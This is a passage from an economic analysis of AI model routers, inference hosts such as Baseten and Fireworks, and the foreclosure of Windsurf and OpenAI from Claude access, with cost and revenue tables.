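A cascade's performance depends on the check that decides when to move a task to a more expensive model. A coding tool can run a program's tests, but no check for legal advice costs as little. Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, estimated the upper limit of a cascade's performance by using the benchmark's own grades as the check. On simulated customer-service tasks, the cascade solved 93% at 23 cents each, while a mid-priced model used for everything solved 81% at 26 cents. The cascade made an average of 1.6 model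 calls per task, and 2.6 on a set of web-browsing tasks, so users would often wait longer. They also tested a cascade that moved up only when a call failed to return. Every call returned, so that cascade used only the cheapest model.

### Routers against a fixed choice

The simplest alternative to a router is to use one good model for everything. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 13 leading models and ten sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several others failed to match it. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, which the researchers could not change. Its score therefore reflects the whole product in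 early 2026 and is weak evidence about its selection method.

Kumar and Saminathan tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks, letting each choose among GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. On three of the four benchmarks, always using one model did at least as well as every router. On the fourth, the best router led by 0.3 points. RouteLLM and the router in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, sent every task to the cheapest model, and Aurelio's router sent nearly every task to the mid-priced one.

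Only the fourth router, vLLM's, varied its choice of model much. To test whether it gave the stronger models the right tasks, Kumar and Saminathan compared it with a random assignment that used each model equally often. The router solved 73.0% of the customer-service tasks and the random assignment 71.1%, a difference that chance could explain. These results reflect default settings more than what routing could achieve. RouteLLM's default threshold was not designed for these models, and Kumar and Saminathan gave Aurelio's router only three example requests for each price level.

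Results also vary widely between routers. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) tested 12 routers, three of them commercial, on 8,400 questions. Two routers cost about 35% less than the best model available to them and lost under 2% in accuracy. A third matched its best model's accuracy but at 378% of the cost. Not Diamond's commercial router came last overall because it often chose expensive models.

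Routers have done better on coding tasks. In *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), no model was best at every kind of task. A router built from a language model and a memory of past tasks performed best, and it cost less than using Claude Opus 4.6 for everything. Simpler trained routers did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The cost comparison is rough because the experimenters could not see how much text the model companies had cached.

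### Switching models in mid-task

Caching matters because a coding tool resends the same growing text in every round. Model companies store text they have already processed and charge less to read it again. The stored text works only with the model that processed it, so a router that switches models pays full price for the whole text.

Suppose a strong model charges $5 per million tokens for new text and 50 cents for cached text, while a weaker model charges $1 for new text. If a task has reached 40,000 tokens, reading them again costs 2 cents on the strong model, which has them cached, and 4 cents on the weaker one, which does not. Switching can still save money if the router stays with the weaker model for several rounds and builds up a cache there, but switching back and forth usually does not.

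*TurnCost* (2026) criticises several published routing methods for leaving this effect out of their cost calculations. It adds that the largest reported savings come from tasks of only 4 to 12 steps, whereas coding tasks are much longer. One remedy is to choose a model at the start and keep it, but then the router must choose for the whole task based only on the opening request.

### What a router saves and what it keeps

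Suppose 70% of a customer's tasks suit a model that costs 1 per task, and the other 30% need a model that costs 10. Using the expensive model for everything costs 10 per task. Perfect routing costs an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, a saving of 6.3. A router that charges a 5% fee on that spending earns 0.185 per task, about 3% of the saving.

Real routers sometimes send an easy task to the expensive model, which wastes 9, or a hard task to the cheap model, which wastes 1 because the customer has to run it again on the expensive one. The table uses the same error rate for easy and hard tasks.

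| Tasks misrouted | Model spending per task | Saving before fee | 5% fee | Saving after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.70 | 6.30 | 0.19 | 6.12 |
| 10% | 4.36 | 5.64 | 0.22 | 5.42 |
| 20% | 5.02 | 4.98 | 0.25 | 4.73 |
| 40% | 6.34 | 3.66 | 0.32 | 3.34 |

These figures leave out the cost of detecting and handling failures. Frontier warns that retries, human review and rework can cancel an apparent saving. If the units are cents and the router misroutes 20% of tasks, six tasks in every 100 fail on the cheap model first. The customer saves $4.73 on those 100 tasks, or 79 cents per failure. An employee paid $47 an hour costs about that much per minute, so the customer loses money if each failure takes more than a minute of that employee's time.

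With a free and perfect check, a cascade would cost 4 per task, because every task would get a cheap attempt and 30% would also need an expensive one. That is only 0.3 more than perfect routing would cost, so a customer with a good check has little reason to pay for predictions.

In the table, the fee also rises as the router gets worse. A customer who uses the expensive model for everything pays a fee of 0.5 per task, and perfect routing cuts the fee by 63%. The router would then need 2.7 times as many tasks to earn the same amount. It may get them, because lower costs can attract new customers and encourage existing ones to submit more tasks. But it still earns more on any given task by choosing the expensive model.

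A router could charge a share of the saving instead. A 10% share would earn it 0.63 per task in this example, more than three times the percentage fee. But it is hard to agree on what the customer would have spent otherwise. A customer who would soon have moved the easy tasks to a cheaper model anyway owes the router very little.

### Why the fee stays low

Stigler argued that a specialist can charge no more than it would cost customers to do the job themselves, and for routing that cost is low. Sacra's *LLM Routing Commoditized Tooling Wins* describes the basic product as forwarding requests, spreading them across suppliers, retrying failures and picking a fallback. Portkey and several open-source projects offer the same functions, and some large companies give gateways away. The expense-management company Ramp says its internal router cut its AI costs by more than 25%, according to Sacra's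 *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* reports that Ramp began selling its own routing service on 19 August 2026.

The evaluations suggest that a new competitor could also do about as well as anyone on quality by using k-nearest neighbours. Li and Zhang's group found that a small, well-chosen set of models offered most of the possible benefit, so the competitor would not need 400. Sacra argues that OpenRouter's traffic gives it better data for routing. That is plausible for choosing hosts, where recent speeds and failures matter, but less convincing for choosing models, because the routers in *The Routing Plateau* gained little accuracy from 13 times as many questions.

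LiteLLM is a free substitute that a company runs on its own servers. It does the usual work of a gateway and enforces budgets. Suppose maintaining it takes half of an engineer's time, which costs $100,000 a year. A company that would otherwise pay a 5% fee then saves money by running LiteLLM if it spends more than $2 million a year on models. In the earlier example, building a gateway from scratch paid off only at $40 million.

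Whoever runs a gateway is also responsible for its security. Gateways are attractive targets because they handle a company's prompts and often hold the keys to its accounts with several model suppliers. On 24 March 2026, LiteLLM suffered a supply-chain compromise, an attack that tampers with software before users install it. Sacra's *Split LLM Gateway Control Planes* concludes that the attack made security part of the buying decision for any team that sends sensitive prompts and keys through a gateway. The attack also gives companies a reason to pay for a managed service, though such a service is a larger target because it handles the prompts of all its customers.

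### OpenRouter's fee, volume and revenue

OpenRouter passes on the model companies' prices and charges a fee when customers buy credit. OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025) set the fee at 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents, so a customer who buys $5 of credit pays 16%. OpenRouter now charges 5.5% on its standard plan and 8% on its business plan, and negotiates with large customers. Customers who use their own accounts with model companies, and so could leave more easily, pay OpenRouter nothing on the first $25,000 of usage a month and 5% above that.

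Part of OpenRouter's fee covers payment processing. At Stripe's usual US price of 2.9% plus 30 cents, processing a $100 card payment costs $3.20, which would leave OpenRouter $2.30 of its $5.50 fee. A company of its size probably pays less.

Published figures for OpenRouter sometimes confuse its revenue with its customers' spending, which is about 20 times larger. Sacra's *OpenRouter at $100M GMV* reports $5 million of annualised revenue on $100 million of spending for May 2025. (GMV, or gross merchandise value, is the customers' spending, and "annualised" means a month's figure multiplied by 12.) The $19 million figure is especially confusing because it was both the annualised spending at the end of 2024 and the annualised revenue at the end of 2025. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (Riley, 2026) puts revenue near $50 million by March 2026.

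Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* gives Sacra's estimate of $140 million a year for July 2026. This is almost certainly revenue, because if it were customer spending, a 5% fee would bring in only $7 million, less than OpenRouter was earning at the end of 2025. Reading it as revenue also fits the growth rate in the title, since $50 million growing by 29% a month reaches about $138 million in four months. Separately, Efrati and Palazzolo's *OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe* puts a price close to $10 billion at about 70 times annualised revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $143 million. At a 5% fee, customers would be spending about $2.8 billion a year.

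The table combines these revenue figures with volume figures. The mid-2025 volume comes from *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. Chowdhry's *OpenRouter* (2026) gives a weekly figure for about November 2025, and Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* gives a daily figure for February 2026. The July volume comes from Asplund, and the August volume comes from the company itself (OpenRouter, 2026).

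| Date of revenue figure | Annualised revenue | Tokens per year at the nearest known pace | Revenue per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $5 million | 100 trillion | 5.0 cents |
| End of 2025 | $19 million | 260 trillion | 7.3 cents |
| March 2026 | $50 million | 365 trillion | 13.7 cents |
| July 2026 | $140 million | 3,000 trillion | 4.7 cents |
| August 2026 | $160 million | 3,650 trillion | 4.4 cents |

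The last column is rough, particularly for March, where the volume is a month older than the revenue. Traffic was growing quickly, so the true figure for March was probably below 13.7 cents.

Asplund reports that revenue per token fell by about 60% after March, which is close to the table's figure. He also says volume nearly tripled, but that is too small an increase to account for revenue of $140 million. Three times the tokens at 40% of the revenue per token would have raised revenue by only a fifth, to $60 million. Revenue of $140 million requires about seven times the tokens, which is much closer to the table's roughly eightfold rise in volume from February to July.

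With a constant percentage fee, a router's revenue depends on the average token price times the number of tokens. If the average price falls by 60%, volume must grow to 2.5 times its previous level to keep revenue the same. Much of this fall came from customers moving work to cheaper models, as Chinese open-weight models passed half of OpenRouter's usage. Routers are supposed to help customers make such switches, but these switches reduced OpenRouter's revenue per token. Its volume has grown fast enough to make up for this so far, but Sacra estimates that monthly revenue growth slowed to about 14% in August.

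### When a router is worth having

Let s be the share of tasks that a cheap model can do, a its cost per task, and b the expensive model's cost per task. Perfect routing saves s(b − a) per task on average, compared with using the expensive model for everything. A customer needs a router only if the cheap model can do some of the tasks but not all of them, because otherwise the customer can pick one model for everything.

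The models' prices must also differ enough to cover the router's fee and its mistakes. If the expensive model in the earlier example cost 1.5 instead of 10, a router that misrouted 20% of tasks would save only 0.16 per task after its fee. That saving would disappear if each failure cost the customer more than 2.6 to deal with, whereas the threshold was 79 at the original price.

These two conditions make routing worthwhile, but the router doesn't have to be independent. A company that sells both the best cheap model and the best expensive one can do the routing itself. GPT-5 has a built-in router that chooses among OpenAI's models. Microsoft's router for its Azure cloud came first overall in the *RouterArena* ranking, although at the time it could choose only among OpenAI's models. An independent router has an advantage only when no single supplier is best in every case and the lead changes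 often enough that customers don't sign up with two suppliers and stop looking. Li and Zhang's group found that different models led in different subjects, which supports OpenRouter's founding belief that "no single model will win every task".

Customers may want OpenRouter as a gateway even if none of this is true. OpenRouter charges the same fee on credit whether the customer names a model or lets OpenRouter choose, so its revenue does not show how much customers value its model selection.

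## Companies that host other firms' models on rented chips

When a router forwards a request for an open-weight model, most of the customer's payment goes to the company that hosts the model. Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI are among the best-known independent hosts. They rent most of their chips, often from cloud companies that offer competing services.

### What a host sells

Customers can pay by the token and share chips with other customers, or pay by the hour for chips that run only their own model. The hourly charge applies even when nobody is using the model. Hosts also sell fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the customer's own examples.

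Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model because its parameters are public, but their copies may differ. For example, a host can store the parameters less precisely to save memory, which can make the answers worse. In September 2025 Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 model, published tests in which some hosts' copies made many more mistakes when calling tools than Moonshot's own service.

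Models that customers have fine-tuned are harder to move to another host. Fireworks AI said in *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* (July 2026) that more than 95% of its tokens come from models specialised on customers' own data.

### The cost of a million tokens

A host's main direct cost is chip rent. The rent for a million tokens is

hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

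where utilisation is the share of the chip's capacity that customers use. A chip that rents for $3 an hour and writes 2,000 tokens a second can produce 7.2 million tokens an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $0.42. At half load, they cost $0.83.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published measured speeds for one day of its own service in early 2025. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, and generated about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each chip was serving nearly 90 users at once. Serving more users together lowers the cost per token but slows each answer.

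The table combines DeepSeek's speed with H100 rental prices. All the prices except the $3 example come from the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

| Rent per chip per hour | Cost per million tokens written, full load | Half load |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 (Vast.ai, the cheapest) | $0.22 | $0.45 |
| $3.00 (example) | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid blocks) | $0.90 | $1.79 |
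| $6.98 (Microsoft Azure, the dearest) | $1.05 | $2.10 |

A host that pays the lowest rent and leaves half its capacity idle has about the same cost as one that pays $3 an hour and sells all of it. Newer chips are faster but cost more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists a median rent of $5.45 an hour for the newest group in November 2026. At that rent, a chip has to generate about 3,400 tokens a second to match the cost in the $3 row.

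Reading tokens costs much less than writing them, especially when the text is cached. DeepSeek calculated its costs assuming chip rent of $2 an hour, which works out at 11 cents per million tokens, counting both reading and writing. Fireworks reports more than $1 billion of annualised revenue on 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 7 cents per million. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts the company's gross margin at about 50%, so its direct costs are probably between 3 and 4 cents per million. Fireworks may have lower costs than DeepSeek did because it has newer chips and its customers often use smaller models.

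### What changes when the host owns the chips

Suppose a host needs 100 chips for 12 hours of the day and 50 for the other 12, but has to rent all 100 around the clock at $3 an hour each. It pays $7,200 a day for 2,400 chip-hours and uses 1,800 of them. If its chips write tokens as fast as DeepSeek's, each million tokens written costs it $0.60.

An owner whose chips cost $2 an hour, including power and wear, would spend $4,800 on the same service, or $0.40 per million tokens. The difference is the cloud company's markup, one of the two markups in double marginalisation. If the owner also uses idle chips for its own applications or research, the hosting business pays only for the hours it uses, and its cost falls to $0.30 per million. DeepSeek did this by moving servers to research and training at night.

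The $0.30 figure overstates the owner's advantage when chips are scarce. If the owner could rent out its chips for $3 an hour, every hour of hosting costs it $3 in lost rent. That raises its real cost to $0.45 per million tokens and cuts its advantage over the renting host from $0.30 to $0.15. The renting host can narrow the gap further by selling its idle hours at a discount. Fireworks, for example, takes 50% off work that customers submit in batches (Gupta, 2026, *Top 5 AI Inference and Model Hosting Platforms (2026)*).

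Renting has an advantage when chip prices fall, because the host can move to cheaper chips while owners still have to pay off theirs. Sacra's *Baseten Asset-Light Multi-Cloud Inference* makes this argument for Baseten. In spring 2026, however, the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour to $4.95 in six weeks, Tunguz reports. A host with a 50% gross margin that rented all its chips at these rates and could not charge its customers more would have ended up losing 7 cents on each dollar of sales.

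A host that rents chips may also have to compete with its own supplier. In February 2026 Baseten charged $6.50 an hour for an H100 and Amazon charged $3.93, according to Chen's company profile, *Baseten*. At those prices, a customer would break even with Baseten if Baseten's software produced 65% more tokens per hour than the customer would get at Amazon. Baseten could also be cheaper for a customer with uneven traffic, because it adds and removes chips automatically. Running an H100 all day at Amazon costs the same as running one for 14.5 hours at Baseten.

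### Ways to compete

Hosts' prices for a standard model are low and fairly close together. After OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Fireworks and Together both charged 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. Groq, which designs its own chips, charged 15 and 75 cents, and Baseten charged 10 and 50. A coding request with 40,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to write would have cost 0.72 cents at Fireworks or Together, 0.75 cents at Groq and 0.50 cents at Baseten. Customers could switch easily, yet Groq's price for this request was 50% more than Baseten's, so some buyers were presumably paying for speed or reliability.

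Much of a host's speed comes from its serving software, and good serving software is now free. The open-source program vLLM divides a chip's memory into small blocks so that little is wasted. Another, SGLang, avoids processing the same text twice when several requests share it. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the venture investor Activant Capital, says each program runs on roughly 400,000 chips. Based on its interviews, Activant puts the advantage of hosts' own software over free programs at about 10% on unmodified models. In the $3 row of the table, that is worth about 4 cents per million tokens.

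The lead is larger on fine-tuned models and some other demanding work, but it may not last. Together's code for a central calculation in language models reached 72% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, compared with 55% for Nvidia's own library. Nvidia soon adopted the same techniques and caught up. Activant expects that within about two years AI will write such code well enough to remove much of the remaining advantage.

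Fine-tuning helps hosts in two other ways. It can raise chip utilisation. Fireworks, for example, can keep one base model on a chip and add a small set of changes for each customer, so hundreds of little-used models don't each need their own chip. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for customers to leave. According to Activant, Fireworks does not let customers take their fine-tuned parameters elsewhere, while Baseten does and uses this as a selling point. Activant thinks Fireworks has the stronger long-term position, but Baseten's growth shows that many customers want the option to leave.

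Privacy terms matter most to hospitals, banks and other regulated customers. Chen reports that Baseten does not store what customers send or receive, and can run its software inside a customer's own cloud account. Rivals can easily copy such a policy. The large cloud companies already have the security approvals many of these customers require, so privacy probably helps Baseten more against other start-ups than against Amazon.

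Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova compete with chips they designed for fast answers. OpenRelay, a start-up that joined the Y Combinator programme in June 2026, sends each request to an Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD chip according to speed, cost and current load. A chip with a higher hourly price can cost less per token. One that costs $5 an hour and produces 3,000 tokens a second generates a million tokens for 46 cents, while one that costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second takes 56 cents. The cheapest chip depends on the model and the load. OpenRelay adapts the software to each type of chip so that its customers don't have to.

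OpenRelay reports $10 million of annualised revenue on 5 trillion tokens a month, or about 17 cents per million tokens. Nexithon Technologies' *OpenRelay's $10M seed* (2026) points out that the company has not disclosed its gross margin, and that cloud companies could restrict the resale of their chips. OpenRelay has some capacity of its own, which makes it less vulnerable to such restrictions but requires more money.

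### Funding and margins

Baseten raised $1.5 billion in June 2026, selling some shares at a valuation of $11 billion and others at $13 billion. In December it raised $3 billion more, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion (Faisal, *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*, 2026; Webrazzi, *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı*, 2026). Venture firms have used such two-price rounds to push up start-up valuations, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Dina (*Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, 2026). If half the money in the December round came in at each price, investors bought in at an average valuation of about $27.9 billion, 7% below the $30 billion headline figure.

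Sacra estimates that Baseten's annualised revenue was $600 million in March 2026. TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* reports that recurring revenue had tripled since the June round. If it was still about $600 million in June, it reached about $1.8 billion by December. The table compares this with Fireworks's figures and Activant's figures for Together.

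| Host | Latest valuation in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | Up to $30 billion | About $1.8 billion | 17 |
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion | Over $1 billion | Up to 17.5 |
| Together | $8.3 billion | Over $1 billion | Up to 8.3 |

The table suggests that investors give some weight to margins when they value hosts. They paid about half as much for a dollar of Together's revenue as for a dollar of Fireworks's, and Sacra's *Baseten Faces Margin Compression* describes Together's business model as low-margin and high-volume. However, *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) quotes one sceptical investor as saying that venture firms were valuing hosts on revenue and ignoring margins.

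Fireworks's gross margin is about 50%, well below Nvidia's 75%, and Fireworks has told investors it is aiming for 60%. The Information reported in May 2026 that renting chips from cloud companies had lowered some hosts' margins in the past. Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* doesn't give a margin, but it reports that revenue grew 20-fold in a year while volume grew 40-fold, so revenue per unit of volume fell by half. Baseten could have maintained its margin only if its costs per unit also fell by at least half.

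Fireworks's revenue per token hardly changed between October 2025 and July 2026. In October, Fireworks had $250 million of annualised revenue and processed 10 trillion tokens a day, and both figures had roughly quadrupled by July. The figures are too rounded to rule out a modest decline in revenue per token. Falling prices for standard models may have affected Fireworks less because most of its customers run their own versions.

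### Hosts that sold or closed

Other hosts were bought or shut down. Nvidia bought OctoAI in 2024, and OctoAI closed its hosting service within weeks. Nvidia bought Lepton AI in 2025, and the network company Cloudflare agreed to buy Replicate later that year. Banana, a small host, closed its service in 2024.

In December 2025 Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq kept its cloud service and appointed a new chief executive. Groq's investors did very well from the deal, but mainly because of its chip technology and engineers, so the deal is weak evidence of the value of a host that rents its chips.

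Nvidia owns shares in Baseten and Fireworks and supplies most of the chips they use. It profits from chip sales whichever host wins, so its investments are weaker evidence of confidence in any one host than an outside investor's. The same applies to CapitalG, the investment arm of Google's parent company, which co-led Baseten's January 2026 funding round, because Baseten pays Google for cloud computing.

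### Durable businesses or early growth

The argument that this layer will last depends on customers staying and spending more. TrustList reports that Baseten's net dollar retention exceeded 400%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including any who had since left, were together spending more than four times as much. In March 2026, Microsoft chose to offer Fireworks's service on Azure, although it had the money to build its own. Activant considers this strong evidence of Fireworks's technical lead. But Microsoft kept the customer relationship and the billing, so it could replace Fireworks later without asking customers to move.

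The opposing case is that fast-growing demand for AI can make even a weak business look strong. faizank argues in *Inference as a Service* that growth can hide poor economics for a long time and that hosts will eventually merge or sell. Retention measured during such a boom is weak evidence of how customers will behave when their own growth slows. Renbarger and Weber say Fireworks has also depended heavily on one customer, the coding tool Cursor.

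The evidence suggests that hosts of customised models have a product that customers cannot easily replace, while hosting standard models looks much more like a commodity. The valuations still assume a lot of growth. If investors one day value Baseten at 20 times its annual profit, it would need to earn $1.5 billion a year to be worth $30 billion. At a 20% profit margin, that would take $7.5 billion of revenue, about four times the December estimate. At a 5% margin, it would take $30 billion, about 17 times the estimate.

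Faisal reports that Baseten now plans to buy its own data-centre capacity. That could save it a supplier's markup and protect it from another jump in rents. But Baseten has no large consumer application to run on idle chips, so it would need enough hosting customers to keep them in use.

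## Cutting off a customer that has become a rival

A tool maker in a dispute with the developer of a closed model has few other places to buy that model. Several developers also sell their own tools, so they may gain by withholding a model from a competing tool maker. Economists call this foreclosure, which means denying a rival an input or customers it needs, or supplying the rival on worse terms.

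The supplier's simplest option is to close the rival's account. It can also withhold a new model from the rival while its own product and favoured customers use it. If another lab takes four months to match that model, a tool maker that waits two months for access misses half of the lead. The supplier can also limit how many requests the rival may send per minute, so that the rival's users wait or see errors at busy times. If its contracts already bar customers from building competing products, the supplier can do any of this later without announcing a new policy.

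Outsiders can see when a supplier closes a customer's account, but a low request limit looks the same whether the supplier is short of chips or wants to hurt the customer.

### Why a monopolist might not bother

Aaron Director, Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing by excluding the firms that buy from it, because it can earn its monopoly profit only once and can do so through the wholesale price.

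Suppose a monopolist supplies a model at a cost of 20 per task. Competing tool makers spend another 30 to turn its output into a finished service, for which buyers will pay 100. The monopolist can charge the tool makers 70 and earn 50. If it replaces them and does the work itself for 30, it still earns 50. If the tool makers could do the work for 25, the monopolist could charge them 75 and earn 55, so replacing them would reduce its profit by 5. A monopolist that cuts off the tool makers therefore probably has a better tool than they do, in which case buyers gain too.

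The argument assumes that the supplier has no competitors, can charge the full monopoly price and can make believable promises to its customers. It also assumes that excluding a firm today does not affect competition later. Since the 1980s, economists have shown that exclusion can be profitable when these assumptions fail.

### How exclusion can pay after all

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole dropped the assumption about promises in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990). Take the earlier example, in which buyers purchase 100 − P units at price P and each unit costs 20. A monopolist earns 1,600 by selling 40 units at 60. Suppose it sells through two retailers and promises each 20 units. Once the first retailer has paid, the supplier can secretly sell the second one 30 units. The retail price drops to 50, and the second retailer's units yield 900 above cost instead of 800. The second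 retailer and the supplier can split the extra 100, while the first retailer loses 200.

The first retailer expects this and refuses to pay the full monopoly price. In Hart and Tirole's model, each retailer ends up with about 27 units, the retail price is about 47 and total profit is about 1,422. If the supplier buys one retailer and stops supplying the other, it earns 1,600 and the price returns to 60. The mechanism depends on secret deals, so it applies better to the large customers that negotiate with model companies than to small ones that pay the published price per token.

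In *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop considered two suppliers that compete to serve two tool makers, which keeps wholesale prices low. One supplier then merges with a tool maker and stops selling to the other. The independent tool maker has to buy from the remaining supplier, which can now charge more. Its costs rise and it raises its prices, so the merged company wins customers and can raise prices too.

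Critics replied that the merged company would be tempted to go back on its refusal to sell. If the remaining supplier charges 10 for output that costs 6, the merged company could offer the same output for 9 and take the sale. The theory therefore works only if the company can commit to refusing. It also weakens with every additional supplier, and the maker of a coding tool today can choose among several American labs and many open-weight models.

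Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can benefit from raising a rival's costs without driving it out of the market. Salop and Thomas Krattenmaker later turned this into a two-part test: the conduct must raise rivals' costs substantially, and the remaining competition must be too weak to keep prices down. A tool maker that loses its best model might survive but need more attempts per task. Customers would be worse off only if they had no other good tool.

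Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman (2002) added that a supplier may exclude a firm in the next layer because that firm could later enter the supplier's own market. Cursor, which used its customers' reactions to train its own model, shows how a tool maker could enter a model supplier's market.

### How many users have to move

A supplier that considers cutting off a rival can compare two sums. It earns u on each unit that it sells to the rival, and u + d when a user moves to its own product, where d is the extra profit from serving the user directly. If a share r of the rival's users move, cutting off the rival earns r(u + d) per unit of former sales. It pays if

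r > u/(u + d)

With u = 3 and d = 2, r must exceed 60% for the supplier to earn more by cutting off the customer. For 100 units, the supplier earns 300 if it keeps selling. If it stops, it earns 250 when 50% of the users move and 350 when 70% do.

Easy switching between models makes such a high share unlikely. If another lab's model is almost as good, 20% of users might leave the tool when it loses the first model. If 70% of those choose the supplier's own tool, r is 14%. If no other model came close, 90% might leave, and if 80% of those chose the supplier's tool, r would be 72%. Routers lower r because they make it quick to change models, but r is higher when a model works best in its developer's own harness.

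The basic formula assumes that the supplier loses all sales to users who don't move, but some may keep buying the same model through another tool or their own account. If a share b do so and the supplier still earns u on them, the threshold falls to (1 − b)u/(u + d).

A shortage of chips also lowers the threshold, because the supplier can sell the freed capacity to someone else. If the supplier earns v per unit from those sales, the threshold is (u − v)/(u + d − v). The table still uses u = 3 and d = 2.

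| Situation after the supplier cuts off the rival | Share of users who must move |
|---|---|
| The supplier cannot replace any lost sales | More than 60% |
| 25% of users keep buying the model another way | More than 45% |
| Other customers take the freed capacity at a profit of 2 per unit | More than 33% |
| Other customers take the freed capacity at a profit of 3 per unit | Any share above zero |

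The last row complicates any dispute about motive, because a real shortage is an innocent reason to drop a customer but also means that dropping a rival costs the supplier almost nothing. The test assumes that d is positive, which may not be true if the supplier sells its own product cheaply to win users.

### Windsurf and Claude

In early June 2025 the coding tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion, though Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the purchase. Windsurf had also lacked direct access to the newer Claude 4 models since their launch. According to The American Bazaar, three other coding tools, Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub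 Copilot, seemed to have access from the first day.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. "It would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited limited computing capacity, which Anthropic was expanding with Amazon's help. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had wanted to pay for full capacity.

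Windsurf soon found other companies to supply the older Claude models, but not Claude 4, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Windsurf withdrew the older models from free users and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. Users could also pick a different model. Google's updated Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A request with 40,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to write therefore cost 7 cents, compared with 15 cents on Claude Sonnet 4, though price alone would not have persuaded users who thought Claude wrote better code.

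Some of the users who insisted on Claude probably moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. Others could move to Cursor or Copilot, or stay with Windsurf and use their own Anthropic accounts, and Anthropic would still earn money from them. The incentive test therefore suggests that Anthropic lost little money by dropping Windsurf if it was also short of chips, whatever its motive.

Anthropic's treatment of other customers is better evidence of the motive. A shortage cannot fully explain why Windsurf lost access while other tools kept it. A plan to protect Claude Code does not explain it either, since Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, Copilot and Devin. OpenAI's purchase then fell through in July 2025. Google hired Mohan and licensed Windsurf's technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, then bought Windsurf. Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude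 models. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, but its expected owner had changed.

This supports Kaplan's explanation that the target was OpenAI. The decision was still foreclosure in the economic sense, and it harmed Windsurf because of a deal that never closed. Competition among coding tools probably suffered little, since several of Windsurf's rivals still offered Claude. But other tool makers learned that they could lose a supplier over a takeover rumour, which gave them a reason to keep a second one ready.

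### Limits on rival labs

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and Anthropic called this a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry and supported safety work, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI added that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

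Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", as The American Bazaar quotes them. They also prohibit reverse engineering, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

One purpose of such terms is to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets a lab copy some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. The incentive test leaves out the profit a supplier loses to this copying. If each unit sold to a rival lab earns the supplier 3 but the copying it allows costs the supplier 4 in future profit, the supplier should stop selling even if no users move to its own product.

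Security is another stated reason. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies more than half owned by groups from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It said these companies could be forced to share data or help their governments' intelligence services, and could use distillation to advance their own models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

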